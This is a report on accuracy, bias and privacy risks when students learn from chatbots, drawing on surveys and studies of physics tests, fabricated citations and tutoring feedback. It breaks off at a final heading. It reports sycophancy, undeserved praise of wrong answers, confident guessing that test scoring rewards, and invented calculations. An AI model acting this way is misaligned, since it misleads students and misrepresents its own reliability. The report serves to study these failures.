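# Accuracy, bias and privacy risks when students learn from ChatGPT-style chatbots

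## How chatbots produce answers, and what accuracy, bias and privacy mean here

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a product that lets people converse with a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then tune to answer requests. Students ask chatbots to explain coursework, provide solutions and comment on drafts. Doing so carries risks to accuracy, because some answers are wrong; of bias, because answers may be worse for some students or subjects than for others; and to privacy, because everything students type goes to a company's computers.

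### How many students use chatbots, and for what

The most recent figures come from Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), which surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026. Seventy percent use AI tools for schoolwork. Of those, 68% use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and only 14% use a tutor built for teaching, so roughly 48% of all American teenagers use a general-purpose tool for schoolwork. Among the users, 45% brainstorm with AI, 43% check a finished answer, 40% ask for feedback on their own writing, and 25% use an answer unchanged. Only 26% of teenagers said a teacher had ever discussed how to tell whether information from AI is accurate.

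*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier survey, from autumn 2025, in which 54% of American teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork and 10% did all or most of it with a chatbot's help. The 70% figure comes from a survey about AI tools in general, so the gap between the two figures is a poor measure of growth.

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports on a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, of whom 94% had used generative AI for assessed work, 61% to explain concepts and 49% to summarise an article. When asked what made them less likely to use it, 35% named false results (down from 51% a year earlier), 32% named biased results and 18% named poor protection of their data. Concern about false results may have fallen because the models improved or because students got used to using them.

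All of this is self-reported. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined actual conversations, using the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at one American university. The histories contained 1,631 chats from December 2022 to January 2024. Besides looking things up, generating text and polishing language, the students used ChatGPT to plan and reflect on their own learning. They also spent effort on what the researchers call conversational repair, which means clarifying or rephrasing after a poor answer.

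### From training text to an answer

Training begins with a very large collection of text, including textbooks, essays, online forums and academic websites. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. This stage, called pretraining, rewards matching the text, and no step checks whether a sentence is true.

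A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so developers tune it. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the LLM towards answers with high predicted ratings. This helps with accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite work in which such tuning reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But the ratings also reflect the raters' preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, which makes a plausible fabrication score better than "I don't know". Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists this among the sources of false answers.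 The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. A student who writes "I got 12 metres per second, that's right, isn't it?" makes such agreement more likely.

The prompt is all the text, images and files given to the model. Besides the student's question, it usually includes the earlier turns of the conversation and company instructions that the user never sees. Two students who type identical words may therefore be sending different prompts. An LLM tutor, meaning an LLM instructed or trained to teach, can be an ordinary LLM with hidden instructions to give hints instead of answers.

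The model then computes a probability for each token that could start the reply. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle until the reply is complete. Before each draw, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the software draws the first twice as often as the second at T = 1 and four times as often at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the first token approaches one.

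This draw is the main reason the same question can get different answers. On 11 May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, through its app, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Such variation is a useful warning sign because it tends to appear when no answer is much more probable than the others. A consistent answer can still be wrong. If a wrong answer has nearly all the probability, the model gives it nearly every time, and a student who asks again to check will probably get the same stable error.

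Extended reasoning and web search are two additions to the basic process that matter for schoolwork. With extended reasoning, the model generates intermediate steps before its final answer, which has brought large gains in mathematics and science. With web search, the software fetches pages and adds their text to the prompt, so the answer can cover events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* says that search tools are on by default for all ChatGPT models, but warns that paywalls or a site's settings can block access to a page.

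### Why a fluent answer can be false

A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that the model presents as fact. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave a university and a year. The other two gave different titles. All three titles were plausible, but none of the chatbots got the title or the year right.

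It is tempting to blame errors in the training text. The same team's later article in *Nature* shows that this cannot be the whole story. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, start from a simpler task: sorting statements into valid and false, when half the test statements are of each kind. Any language model can do this job if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

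error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, and δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are at the threshold. Both are usually small. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and pretraining reduces δ. So where the model cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, it must also generate false ones, even if every sentence it trained on was correct.

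The sorting task is easy for spelling and grammar, which follow patterns that recur throughout the text, but hopeless for a birthday that the training text never mentions, because no pattern leads to it. In a simplified setting, the team derive a rule of thumb that the share of hallucinated facts after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. By the same logic, a chatbot should be more reliable on the outline of photosynthesis than on the page number of a quotation, but its prose will be equally smooth in both cases, because smooth prose is what training teaches best.

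The theorem concerns models fresh from pretraining, and later tuning should remove much of the problem. Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem persists because developers choose models by their scores on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. In their example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it slightly outscored GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

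They also ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same questions with the scoring rule written into the prompt. The models declined more often as the stated penalty for an error rose. But when a wrong answer lost three points and a right one earned one, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that declined every question. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, so these results are weak evidence of how often chatbots make mistakes on ordinary coursework. They do show that the models' guessing was poorly matched to the penalty, even when the prompt stated it. Generating two answers and declining if they disagreed reduced errors in all four models but also removed some correct answers. This method would not catch an error that a model repeats in both answers.

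Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of it across all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, holds that accuracy will never reach 100% but that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how to define hallucination. Xu and colleagues count any answer that doesn't match the truth, including "I don't know", while OpenAI doesn't count abstentions. OpenAI's definition is more useful for students, because "I don't know" does them far less harm than a made-up answer stated with confidence.

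### How bias gets from the training text into answers

Bias here means a systematic difference in the content or quality of answers, without good reason, depending on a person's group or on a region or culture. One cause is that models are less reliable on facts that appear rarely in their training text. The internet holds far more text about some countries, and in some languages, than others. A fact about a well-covered place may appear thousands of times in the training text, and an equally important fact about a neglected place only once. A model can therefore be accurate on the first and unreliable on the second, even though nobody designed it that way.

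Stereotypes in the training text are another source of bias. A model that learns which words go together also learns which jobs and traits people have habitually linked with particular names, dialects and identities. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 empirical studies of LLMs in education, cites research in which prompts with male-associated names drew more confident or positive assessments than equivalent prompts with female-associated names. Tuning can reduce such associations, but it can also add new ones, because the raters' idea of a good answer, including its tone and cultural assumptions, becomes the standard for every user.

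Comparing names is a simple form of paired-prompt audit, in which a researcher gives a chatbot the same task repeatedly, changes only the description of the student, and compares the answers. The researcher might submit one essay for feedback a hundred times under each of two names, then score the replies for length, praise, or number of corrections. Repetition is essential because replies to the same prompt vary randomly. A gap between the names is evidence of bias only if it is larger than chance would produce. To test for bias about regions, the researcher keeps the student's description the same and changes the region in the question.

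An audit of this kind isolates a cause well because nothing else in the prompt has changed. It is less realistic, though, because auditors often state a student's race or disability outright, whereas a real student may reveal it slowly or never. Some differences in the answers are also appropriate, since a ten-year-old and an undergraduate should get different explanations of gravity. The auditor therefore has to argue that a difference lacks a good reason, and people may disagree about that even when they accept the numbers.

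### Where the typed text goes

The models behind the main chatbots run in data centres, so the app or web page encrypts the student's text and sends it to the company's servers. Encryption protects the text on the way, but the servers must decrypt it to build the prompt and run the model. They send back the reply and normally save both sides of the exchange in the account's history. If the chatbot searches the web, it may send a query based on the conversation to another service.

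Participants in the study by Ammari and colleagues exported their accumulated chat histories from OpenAI's website, and the oldest conversations were more than a year old. The files contained no explicit links to email addresses or phone numbers, but the researchers still treated them as sensitive because the content of a conversation can reveal who someone is. In data protection, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It includes quasi-identifiers, which are details that don't name anyone but can help single someone out when combined, such as a small school, a rare illness and a part-time job.

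Storing conversations raises the question of retention, which is how long the company keeps them, including after the user deletes them. If conversations are also used for training, models can memorise identifiable data and later reproduce it, as Delikoura and colleagues note. What a company may do with conversations depends largely on whether the student has a consumer account, under the company's standard terms, or a school account, under a contract with a school or university. Students do not always stay with what the school offers. In the Common Sense Media survey, 44% of those who used AI for schoolwork had met a block on a school network or device, and 59% of that group switched to a personal device.

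### How to measure each risk

The usual measure of accuracy is the share of answers that are wrong. An error rate of 10% may mean that a chatbot gets every question wrong one time in ten, or that it gets one question in ten wrong every time. Asking again will often expose the mistake in the first case but never in the second. Studies that repeat each question can distinguish the two cases.

Researchers measure bias by comparing a chatbot's results on the same task across groups or regions. A chatbot could be highly accurate on average and still be biased if its few errors fell mostly on one group. Privacy has no equivalent score. Researchers can count how many conversations contain personal data, but to assess the exposure they also need to describe which data reaches whom, for what purpose and for how long.

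Each of these results describes one model, with specific settings, on a specific date. The chatbots given the dissertation question had no web search, so the results may not hold with search switched on. Adding one sentence about scoring to the prompt changed how often four leading models declined to answer. Companies also replace the model behind a product without renaming it, so "ChatGPT" in a 2023 study and "ChatGPT" on a student's phone in December 2026 are different systems. Privacy findings also go out of date, because a company can rewrite its terms without changing the model.

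## GPT-5.1 on two physics tests: how often answers are wrong

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) of Duke University asked GPT-5.1 each physics question 100 times. They wanted wrong answers to show to 38 engineering students in a survey, but the repetition also let them distinguish occasional errors from consistent ones.

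The researchers tested GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's programming interface (API), which software developers use in place of the ChatGPT app. They used 20 of the 30 questions in the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of basic Newtonian mechanics, and 26 of the 32 in the Conceptual Survey of Electricity and Magnetism. They gave the model each question as a screenshot that included the answer options. Each trial was a new conversation at a temperature of 1.0, and the model could reply only with a single letter from A to E.

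GPT-5.1 was right in 1,525 of 2,000 mechanics trials (76.25%) and in 1,485 of 2,600 electricity trials (57.12%). A blind guess among five options would be right 20% of the time.

The errors behind these averages were spread unevenly across questions. In mechanics, the model got 11 of the 20 questions right in all 100 trials and three more right in 98. It got another three wrong every time, and on two of those it chose the same wrong letter in all 100 trials. On the remaining three, it was right in 131 of 300 trials. The three questions it never got right therefore account for 300 of the 475 wrong answers in mechanics.

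The electricity test also had 11 questions that GPT-5.1 always got right, but on the other 15 it was right in only 385 of 1,500 trials. It got two of those 15 wrong every time. On some others it was right 2% to 10% of the time, and most of its wrong answers to each question were the same option. On several more, its answers were split between two or more options, and it was right 30% to 50% of the time.

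The 24% error rate in mechanics would therefore mean that a student faces almost no risk of a wrong answer on most questions and a near-certain wrong answer on a few. A student who sees only the answer letter can't tell which questions those are.

### Why asking again does not cure a stable error

On one electricity question, GPT-5.1 picked the same wrong option in 87% of trials. Suppose a student asks such a question five times and accepts any answer that comes up at least three times. The chance that the wrong option wins is

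10 × 0.87³ × 0.13² + 5 × 0.87⁴ × 0.13 + 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.11 + 0.37 + 0.50 ≈ 0.98

The three terms are the chances of getting the wrong option exactly three, four and five times. Voting raises the chance of this wrong answer from 87% on a single try to about 98% with a majority of five. In the Duke trials, the remaining 13% of answers were other wrong options, so more votes would not have helped.

By the same arithmetic, voting helps when the model's most frequent answer is correct. If the model is right 60% of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong option, the majority answer from five attempts is right about 68% of the time. Voting makes the most frequent answer come up even more often, but a student who needed to ask doesn't know whether that answer is right.

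Researchers call this kind of voting self-consistency. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested it on hard science problems with small LLMs, and on most of the problems a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample. Neither agreement among the samples nor the spread of the token probabilities identified the problems on which voting would hurt accuracy. Students mostly use larger models on easier questions, so they should see this problem less often, though the mechanism is the same.

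Extended reasoning makes agreement between a model's answers harder to interpret. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. A model that reasons may make fewer mistakes, but those that remain look more reliable because its wrong answers agree more often.

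Rewording a question can correct an error that persists when the question is repeated. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, tested GPT-5.2 on a physics questionnaire translated from Italian. One question used the word "comoving", which has associations with Einstein's relativity that the Italian phrase lacks. GPT-5.2, with reasoning off, got it wrong in 97% of tries, although 87% of students had answered it correctly. When the researchers replaced the word with "attached", the model was right 80% of the time. The researchers knew to reword the question because they knew the correct answer. A student who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether rewording is needed or has helped, which is a reason to check against a textbook or worked solution instead.

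### True-or-false questions and the correction for guessing

A test with only two possible answers makes a model look better than it is, because guessing alone earns half the marks. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true or false. GPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time in mid-2024, and GPT-5 mini was right 80% in mid-2025.

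The usual correction for guessing is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

The 80% score could mean that the model can answer 60% of the questions and picks at random on the other 40%, getting half of those right. Adjusting the 2024 result for guessing in the same way lowers it to 53%. The Duke questions have five options, so random guessing would score 20%, and the adjusted scores are about 70% in mechanics and 46% in electricity.

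For the business hypotheses, though, a coin is too weak an opponent. GPT-5 mini was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original studies had failed to support. Even if it got every supported hypothesis right, an overall score of 80% is possible only if at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported. A program that answered "true" every time would therefore have scored at least 76%. With that as the baseline, the corrected score is about a sixth at best:

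(0.80 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.17

Cicek and colleagues interpret the 16.4% as a strong predisposition to confirm whatever statement the model receives, which would be close to sycophancy. Another possible explanation is that journals mostly publish hypotheses that were supported, so a model trained on their articles may have learned that "true" is usually the right answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a model like this is unlikely to answer "no" when a student asks whether a plausible but false claim is true.

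Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, a summary for the press, stresses inconsistency and quotes Cicek on cases with "five true, five false". But in the full 2025 results, the model was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses, wrong all ten times on 13.9%, and changed its answer at least once on the remaining 13.2%. So for slightly more than half of the hypotheses with any error, repeating the question would not have exposed it. The always-wrong share was also 13.9% in 2024, even though the newer model was more consistent overall.

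These results are a poor estimate of error rates on homework. Whether a marketing hypothesis held up depends on the sample and the measurements, so an expert who saw only the hypothesis would get some wrong too. GPT-5 mini was also the small, free version of its generation. The study is more useful as a warning about scoring, because 80% accuracy can look good but may be barely better than always answering yes.

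### Errors in explanations and references

Students ask chatbots for explanations more often than for answers to multiple-choice questions. Bröse, Spielmann and Tode (2026), in *ChatGPT as economics tutor*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1-preview explain 56 economic concepts and answer 25 multiple-choice questions, with an introductory textbook as the reference. They judged the newer models very accurate and the risk of misinformation manageable for basic, knowledge-based questions. Their main worry was that ChatGPT gave every answer with complete confidence, which makes errors hard to recognise.

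The detailed figures come from the working-paper version, *ChatGPT as Economics Tutor* (2025), as quoted in *How good is ChatGPT as an economics tutor?* (2025), a post on an economics lecturer's blog. An important part of the explanation was inaccurate or misleading in 28.6% of GPT-3.5's outputs, 17.8% of GPT-4o's and 12.5% of o1-preview's (7 of 56 concepts). More than three-quarters of all errors were factual. In about 65% of o1-preview's inaccurate responses, a student could not have found the mistake without extensive research outside the chat.

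On the multiple-choice questions, the three models correctly judged 67%, 91% and 93% of the answer options. These are percentages of individual options, and each question has several. If a question had four options and the errors were independent, o1-preview would judge all four correctly about 75% of the time (0.93⁴).

The models also gave weak examples. More than half of even o1-preview's examples scored three or lower on the researchers' marking grid, which means unhelpful or worse. The blog's author objects that it is a little unfair to fault a single reply for lack of detail, since a student can ask a follow-up question. That seems right for missing detail, but follow-up questions help less with factual errors, because the student has no reason to ask about them.

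References are easier to mark because a cited article either exists or doesn't. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 84 short papers like those set in first-year composition courses at American universities. The papers contained 636 citations. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations, and GPT-4 invented 18% of its own.

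GPT-4o did no better on a narrower set of subjects. In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental disorders and checked all 176 citations for *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. Thirty-five (19.9%) were fabricated and another 64 cited real works but had errors such as a wrong year or volume number, leaving fewer than half both real and free of errors.

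The rate depended heavily on the subject. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied of the three. In a specialised review of digital treatments for binge eating, it invented 46%. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models hallucinate most on facts that appear rarely in the training text, though three disorders are too few to establish it. This pattern is a problem for students, who most want help finding sources on obscure topics.

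GPT-4o supplied a DOI, the permanent identifier of a published article, for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. A student who checks only that the link works will accept these references as real. Catching the error requires comparing the title on the page with the title in the reference.

### Why the Duke scores look so low beside FrontierMath

The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%. It seems odd that GPT-5.1, which is only months older than GPT-6 Astra, scored 57% on introductory electricity.

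The Duke results don't directly measure GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, and OpenAI had already followed GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 by December 2025. The Duke set-up also probably made GPT-5.1 look weaker than it was. Tufino and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4, a much older model, scored over 80% on the Force Concept Inventory, though the comparison is loose because the question sets differ. Both tests have been public for decades, which should have helped GPT-5.1, since the questions and answers may well be in its training text.

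#### Images

A model can misread a screenshot before it starts on the physics. Two studies compared text-only questions with questions that included a figure. Bralin and Rebello (2026, *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*) gave OpenAI's o4-mini 1,203 problems from a standard undergraduate textbook, five times each. In October 2025, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026, *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*) gave four models 433 electrical and computer engineering questions in Persian and in English.

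| Model | Study | Text only | With a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Bralin and Rebello | 96% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad | 84% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad | 83% | 72% |
| Grok 4 | Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad | 82% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad | 83% | 54% |

The gap could be very large within one topic. On the textbook's chapter about motion along a straight line, o4-mini got 100% on text-only problems and 46% on those with images. Misreading may not explain the whole gap, since problems with figures may also be harder in other ways. But *SeePhys Pro* (2026), which varied how much of a problem appeared in images, found the same weakness in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. When problems were given as text, the models' errors were mostly in the physics. Errors in reading figures became more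 common as more of the problem appeared in images.

Tufino and colleagues had each model describe the picture before solving the problem, so they could see where errors began. They used 21 questions on relative motion that had never appeared online, and submitted each one 30 times as a screenshot between December 2025 and January 2026. Misread drawings caused most of the failures. A model can misread an arrow, apply the physics correctly, and reach the same wrong answer every time. On one question about adding velocities, GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option in all 30 tries, while about 84% of students answered correctly.

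Models did better on some other tests with diagrams. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that the newest models it tested performed strongly, including on tasks with free-body and Feynman diagrams. In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025), GPT-5 Thinking scored 27 and 25 out of 30 on two final exams. Its errors were concentrated on circuit diagrams and on ray diagrams that students were meant to draw with a ruler. Typing out a circuit's values and connections, as well as uploading the picture, is an easy precaution.

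#### One-letter answers and missing reasoning

Without extended reasoning, a model that must reply with one letter has generated no working beforehand, so the letter is a first impression.

Deutsch and Oca do not state which reasoning setting they used. The API's default for GPT-5.1 is "none", according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.1*. If they kept that default, the model answered without first working through the questions in reasoning tokens.

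The engineering exams suggest that asking for only a short answer does little by itself to reduce accuracy. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad also asked for only the option number, but with reasoning on, and all four models got more than 80% of the text-only questions right. The web interface they used may also have let the models search, so they could have looked up some of the answers.

The relative-motion questions show more clearly what reasoning adds. GPT-5.2 averaged 73% with reasoning off, even though the prompt asked it to write out its steps, and 85% to 86% with reasoning on. On a question about a fluid on a frictionless slope, its accuracy rose from 7% to 90% at the high setting. Students using the app may get answers produced with or without reasoning. Bralin and Rebello note that OpenAI describes GPT-5 as using a router that sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to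 a reasoning model. A question that looks easy but contains a trap could well go to the fast model.

### Newer models on course questions

The best recent evidence on undergraduate material comes from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Yale-led study. It tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning turned on. The questions were text-only and included 100 from a collection of undergraduate physics exercises. The models initially scored 83%, 78% and 87%, respectively, averaged over four attempts.

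Physicists then examined the 22 undergraduate questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had missed on every attempt in a separate run. They traced 18 of the misses to a flawed question or answer key and three to the marking software, leaving one real error by the model. After the researchers removed the flawed questions and corrected the marking, the scores rose to 92%, 88% and 91%. The same audit of another benchmark found that the software had marked P/(3√6) wrong because the answer key gave the equal expression √6P/18.

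These corrected scores may be slightly too high. The physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, so if a model's wrong answer matched a wrong answer key, it still counted as right. The exercises also came from public sources that may be in the training text. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that current models often fail well-posed textbook physics questions when they receive them as text and have time to reason.

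Coursework may be harder than that. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) collected homework and exam problems that university instructors had used repeatedly in more than 20 scientific and technical fields, with the instructors' solutions. In February 2026 the best model, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.69%. The models could often answer intermediate steps when asked about them one at a time, but failed to carry correct intermediate results through a long solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% in the Yale study. Images, longer problems or stricter marking may explain some of the gap, but neither study shows how much.

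Newer models also still repeat some errors across attempts. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions, drawn from all six benchmarks they audited, that GPT-5.6-Sol answered correctly at most once in four attempts, even after the corrections. One question, about sodium light passing through two slits, included an explicit instruction not to use a certain wavelength. The model used it in all four attempts, though the rest of the physics was correct.

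## Errors when a chatbot checks or tutors a student's work

Checking a student's answer is a different task from solving the problem. The chatbot has to judge the answer, locate the mistake and explain it, and it can get the explanation wrong even when the correct solution is in its prompt. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, can also affect the reply. Students who start out wrong are most at risk, because a chatbot that simply agrees with them confirms their mistake.

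### Feedback on a statistics exam

In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) examined feedback on a mock exam in an introductory statistics course at LMU Munich. In January 2024, 70 students worked through up to 38 tasks on the StudyLabs platform, which got feedback from the June 2023 version of GPT-4. For each task, the platform sent the model the question, the student's answer, the marking guidelines and the instructor's correct solution, so the model did not have to solve the task itself.

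Of the 2,389 pieces of feedback, 167 (6.99%) contained at least one error, and only 13 of the 38 tasks had no faulty feedback. At that average rate, a student who received feedback on all 38 tasks would get two or three faulty replies (38 × 0.07 ≈ 2.7). The researchers defined errors broadly, as anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student, including single wrong words. But one author screened all the feedback and a second checked only what the first had flagged, so the count leaves out any error the first author missed.

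Two tasks account for 64 of the 167 errors. One asked for quartiles from a new table, and in 34 replies GPT-4 used the table from an earlier part of the exercise. The other used a yes-or-no variable for whether a household had children, coded as 1 or 0, and 30 replies treated it as the number of children. One of those replies gave this calculation, rounded here, for a household with two children:

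259.02 + 0.27891 × 2,700 − 66.72 × 2 = 945.36

The left side actually equals 878.64. The formula gives 945.36 only if the final 2 is changed to a 1, which is the correct coding. GPT-4 probably copied the result from the instructor's solution and added a false calculation. Another 14 replies similarly showed the instructor's formula for chi-squared, a measure of association between two categorical variables, but explained a different method of calculating it. Supplying the correct solution therefore prevents errors in the final answer better than it prevents errors in the explanation.

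Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students can easily spot from false explanations that sound convincing. In ten replies, GPT-4 rejected a correct answer of 0.3021 euros because the instructor's solution said 30 cents. Another reply brought birds and fish into a question about owning cats and dogs. Such errors waste time, and an insecure student may believe the rejection, but most students will notice the mistake. They are much less likely to notice the error in six replies that implied Spearman's correlation works only for continuous variables, when it also suits ranked data. Eight more replies confused ranked categories with unranked ones. First-semester students are still learning these distinctions, so they have little to check the explanations against.

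Most of the errors (137 of 167) came in feedback on incorrect answers. Since students answered incorrectly about 52% of the time, the error rate was about 11% for feedback on incorrect answers and 2.6% for feedback on correct ones. At those rates, a student who got 30 of the 38 tasks wrong would receive three or four faulty replies, and a student who got eight wrong would receive fewer than two. One likely reason is that correcting a wrong answer takes an explanation, which leaves more room for error than a one-sentence confirmation. The gap may be overstated, though, because if the platform's own marks decided which answers counted as incorrect, some of them were right answers that it had rejected.

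Whether 7% is acceptable depends on the alternative. The course has about 300 students, too many for instructors to comment on each person's answers, so the realistic alternative is no individual feedback. In an end-of-course survey, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as rather or very useful. This is a good sign for motivation but weak evidence of accuracy, because students' ratings can't reflect errors they haven't noticed.

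### The Wollongong law tutor

A chatbot tutor has to respond to whatever the student types next, whereas an exam platform comments once on a finished answer. Alimardani and Jane (2025), in *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All*, built an LLM tutor called SmartTest for a criminal law course at the University of Wollongong in Australia and tried it in class in late 2023. It ran on the same version of GPT-4 as the Munich exam. Its hidden prompt contained questions, an answer guide and instructions, including one to use the Socratic method (asking guiding questions instead of giving answers). Students used SmartTest for up to ten minutes per session, and their human tutors then went over the correct answers with the class.

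The researchers read the conversations and counted those in which SmartTest gave wrong or confusing feedback, or failed to correct a wrong or partial answer.

| Round | Type of question | Conversations | With at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short hypothetical case | 39 | 43.6% |
| 2 | Hypothetical case | 43 | 53.5% |
| 3 | Hypothetical case | 38 | 39.5% |
| 4 | Several short-answer questions | 26 | 26.9% |
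| 5 | Several questions with answers of a few words | 32 | 6.3% |

These rates are the share of conversations with at least one error, while the much lower 7% in Munich is the share of single replies with one. If each reply independently had a 5% chance of containing an error, about 40% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The two systems may therefore have been about equally reliable per reply.

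Many of the problems involved undeserved praise. SmartTest asked one student how much an early guilty plea reduces a sentence. The student typed "yay", apparently in reaction to praise for the previous answer, and SmartTest called this absolutely correct before stating that the reduction was 10%. Another student applied the rules of "extended joint criminal enterprise" instead of those of "joint criminal enterprise", and SmartTest did not correct the mistake. Alimardani and Jane counted praise for a wrong answer as an error even when the correct answer followed. This seems right, because a student who reads "correct" may not read further.

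Both errors in the fifth round were on the same question, which required the answer "specific deterrence and rehabilitation". Two students answered "rehabilitation" first and "deterrence" on their second try, and SmartTest accepted this. When other students answered "deterrence" first, SmartTest asked them to try again or corrected them. The researchers had tested many possible student responses before the class, but not "rehabilitation" followed by "deterrence". A teacher who tests a chatbot tutor in advance will probably miss some orders too.

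Such praise resembles sycophancy, but the instructions may have contributed. The fifth round's prompt included instructions to be positive, encouraging and funny, and to use lots of emojis. The study had no comparison version without this line, so it can't show how much of the praise came from the model's own tendency and how much from the prompt. The cause of the improvement from 54% to 6% is also uncertain. The questions became simpler, but the researchers also refined the prompts, sometimes more than 20 times before a class, and set the temperature to zero from the third round.

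#### Did later models do better?

Alimardani and Jane took five conversations in which GPT-4 had responded badly and had GPT-4 and six later OpenAI models each generate a new last reply three times. They scored every reply out of five. Average scores were higher than the original GPT-4's by 2.0 points for GPT-4o, 1.9 for GPT-4.5, 1.3 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.6 for o1 and 0.1 for o3-mini, but 0.7 points lower for o1-mini.

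The University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*, a summary by the same researchers, stresses that newer models did not consistently outperform older ones. That is accurate, but five of the six newer models scored higher on average than the original, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo did no worse than it on any of the five conversations. The three models with extended reasoning came last, although reasoning helps a lot with physics problems. Scores also varied between attempts, by as much as 3.5 points for o3-mini on one conversation.

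Fifteen replies per model are too few to rank the models. The researchers chose conversations in which the old model had failed, which favoured the newer ones, but they also used prompts they had refined on the old model, which favoured it. The most recent model tested dates from February 2025, so the results may not hold for current chatbots.

### When the student mentions an answer

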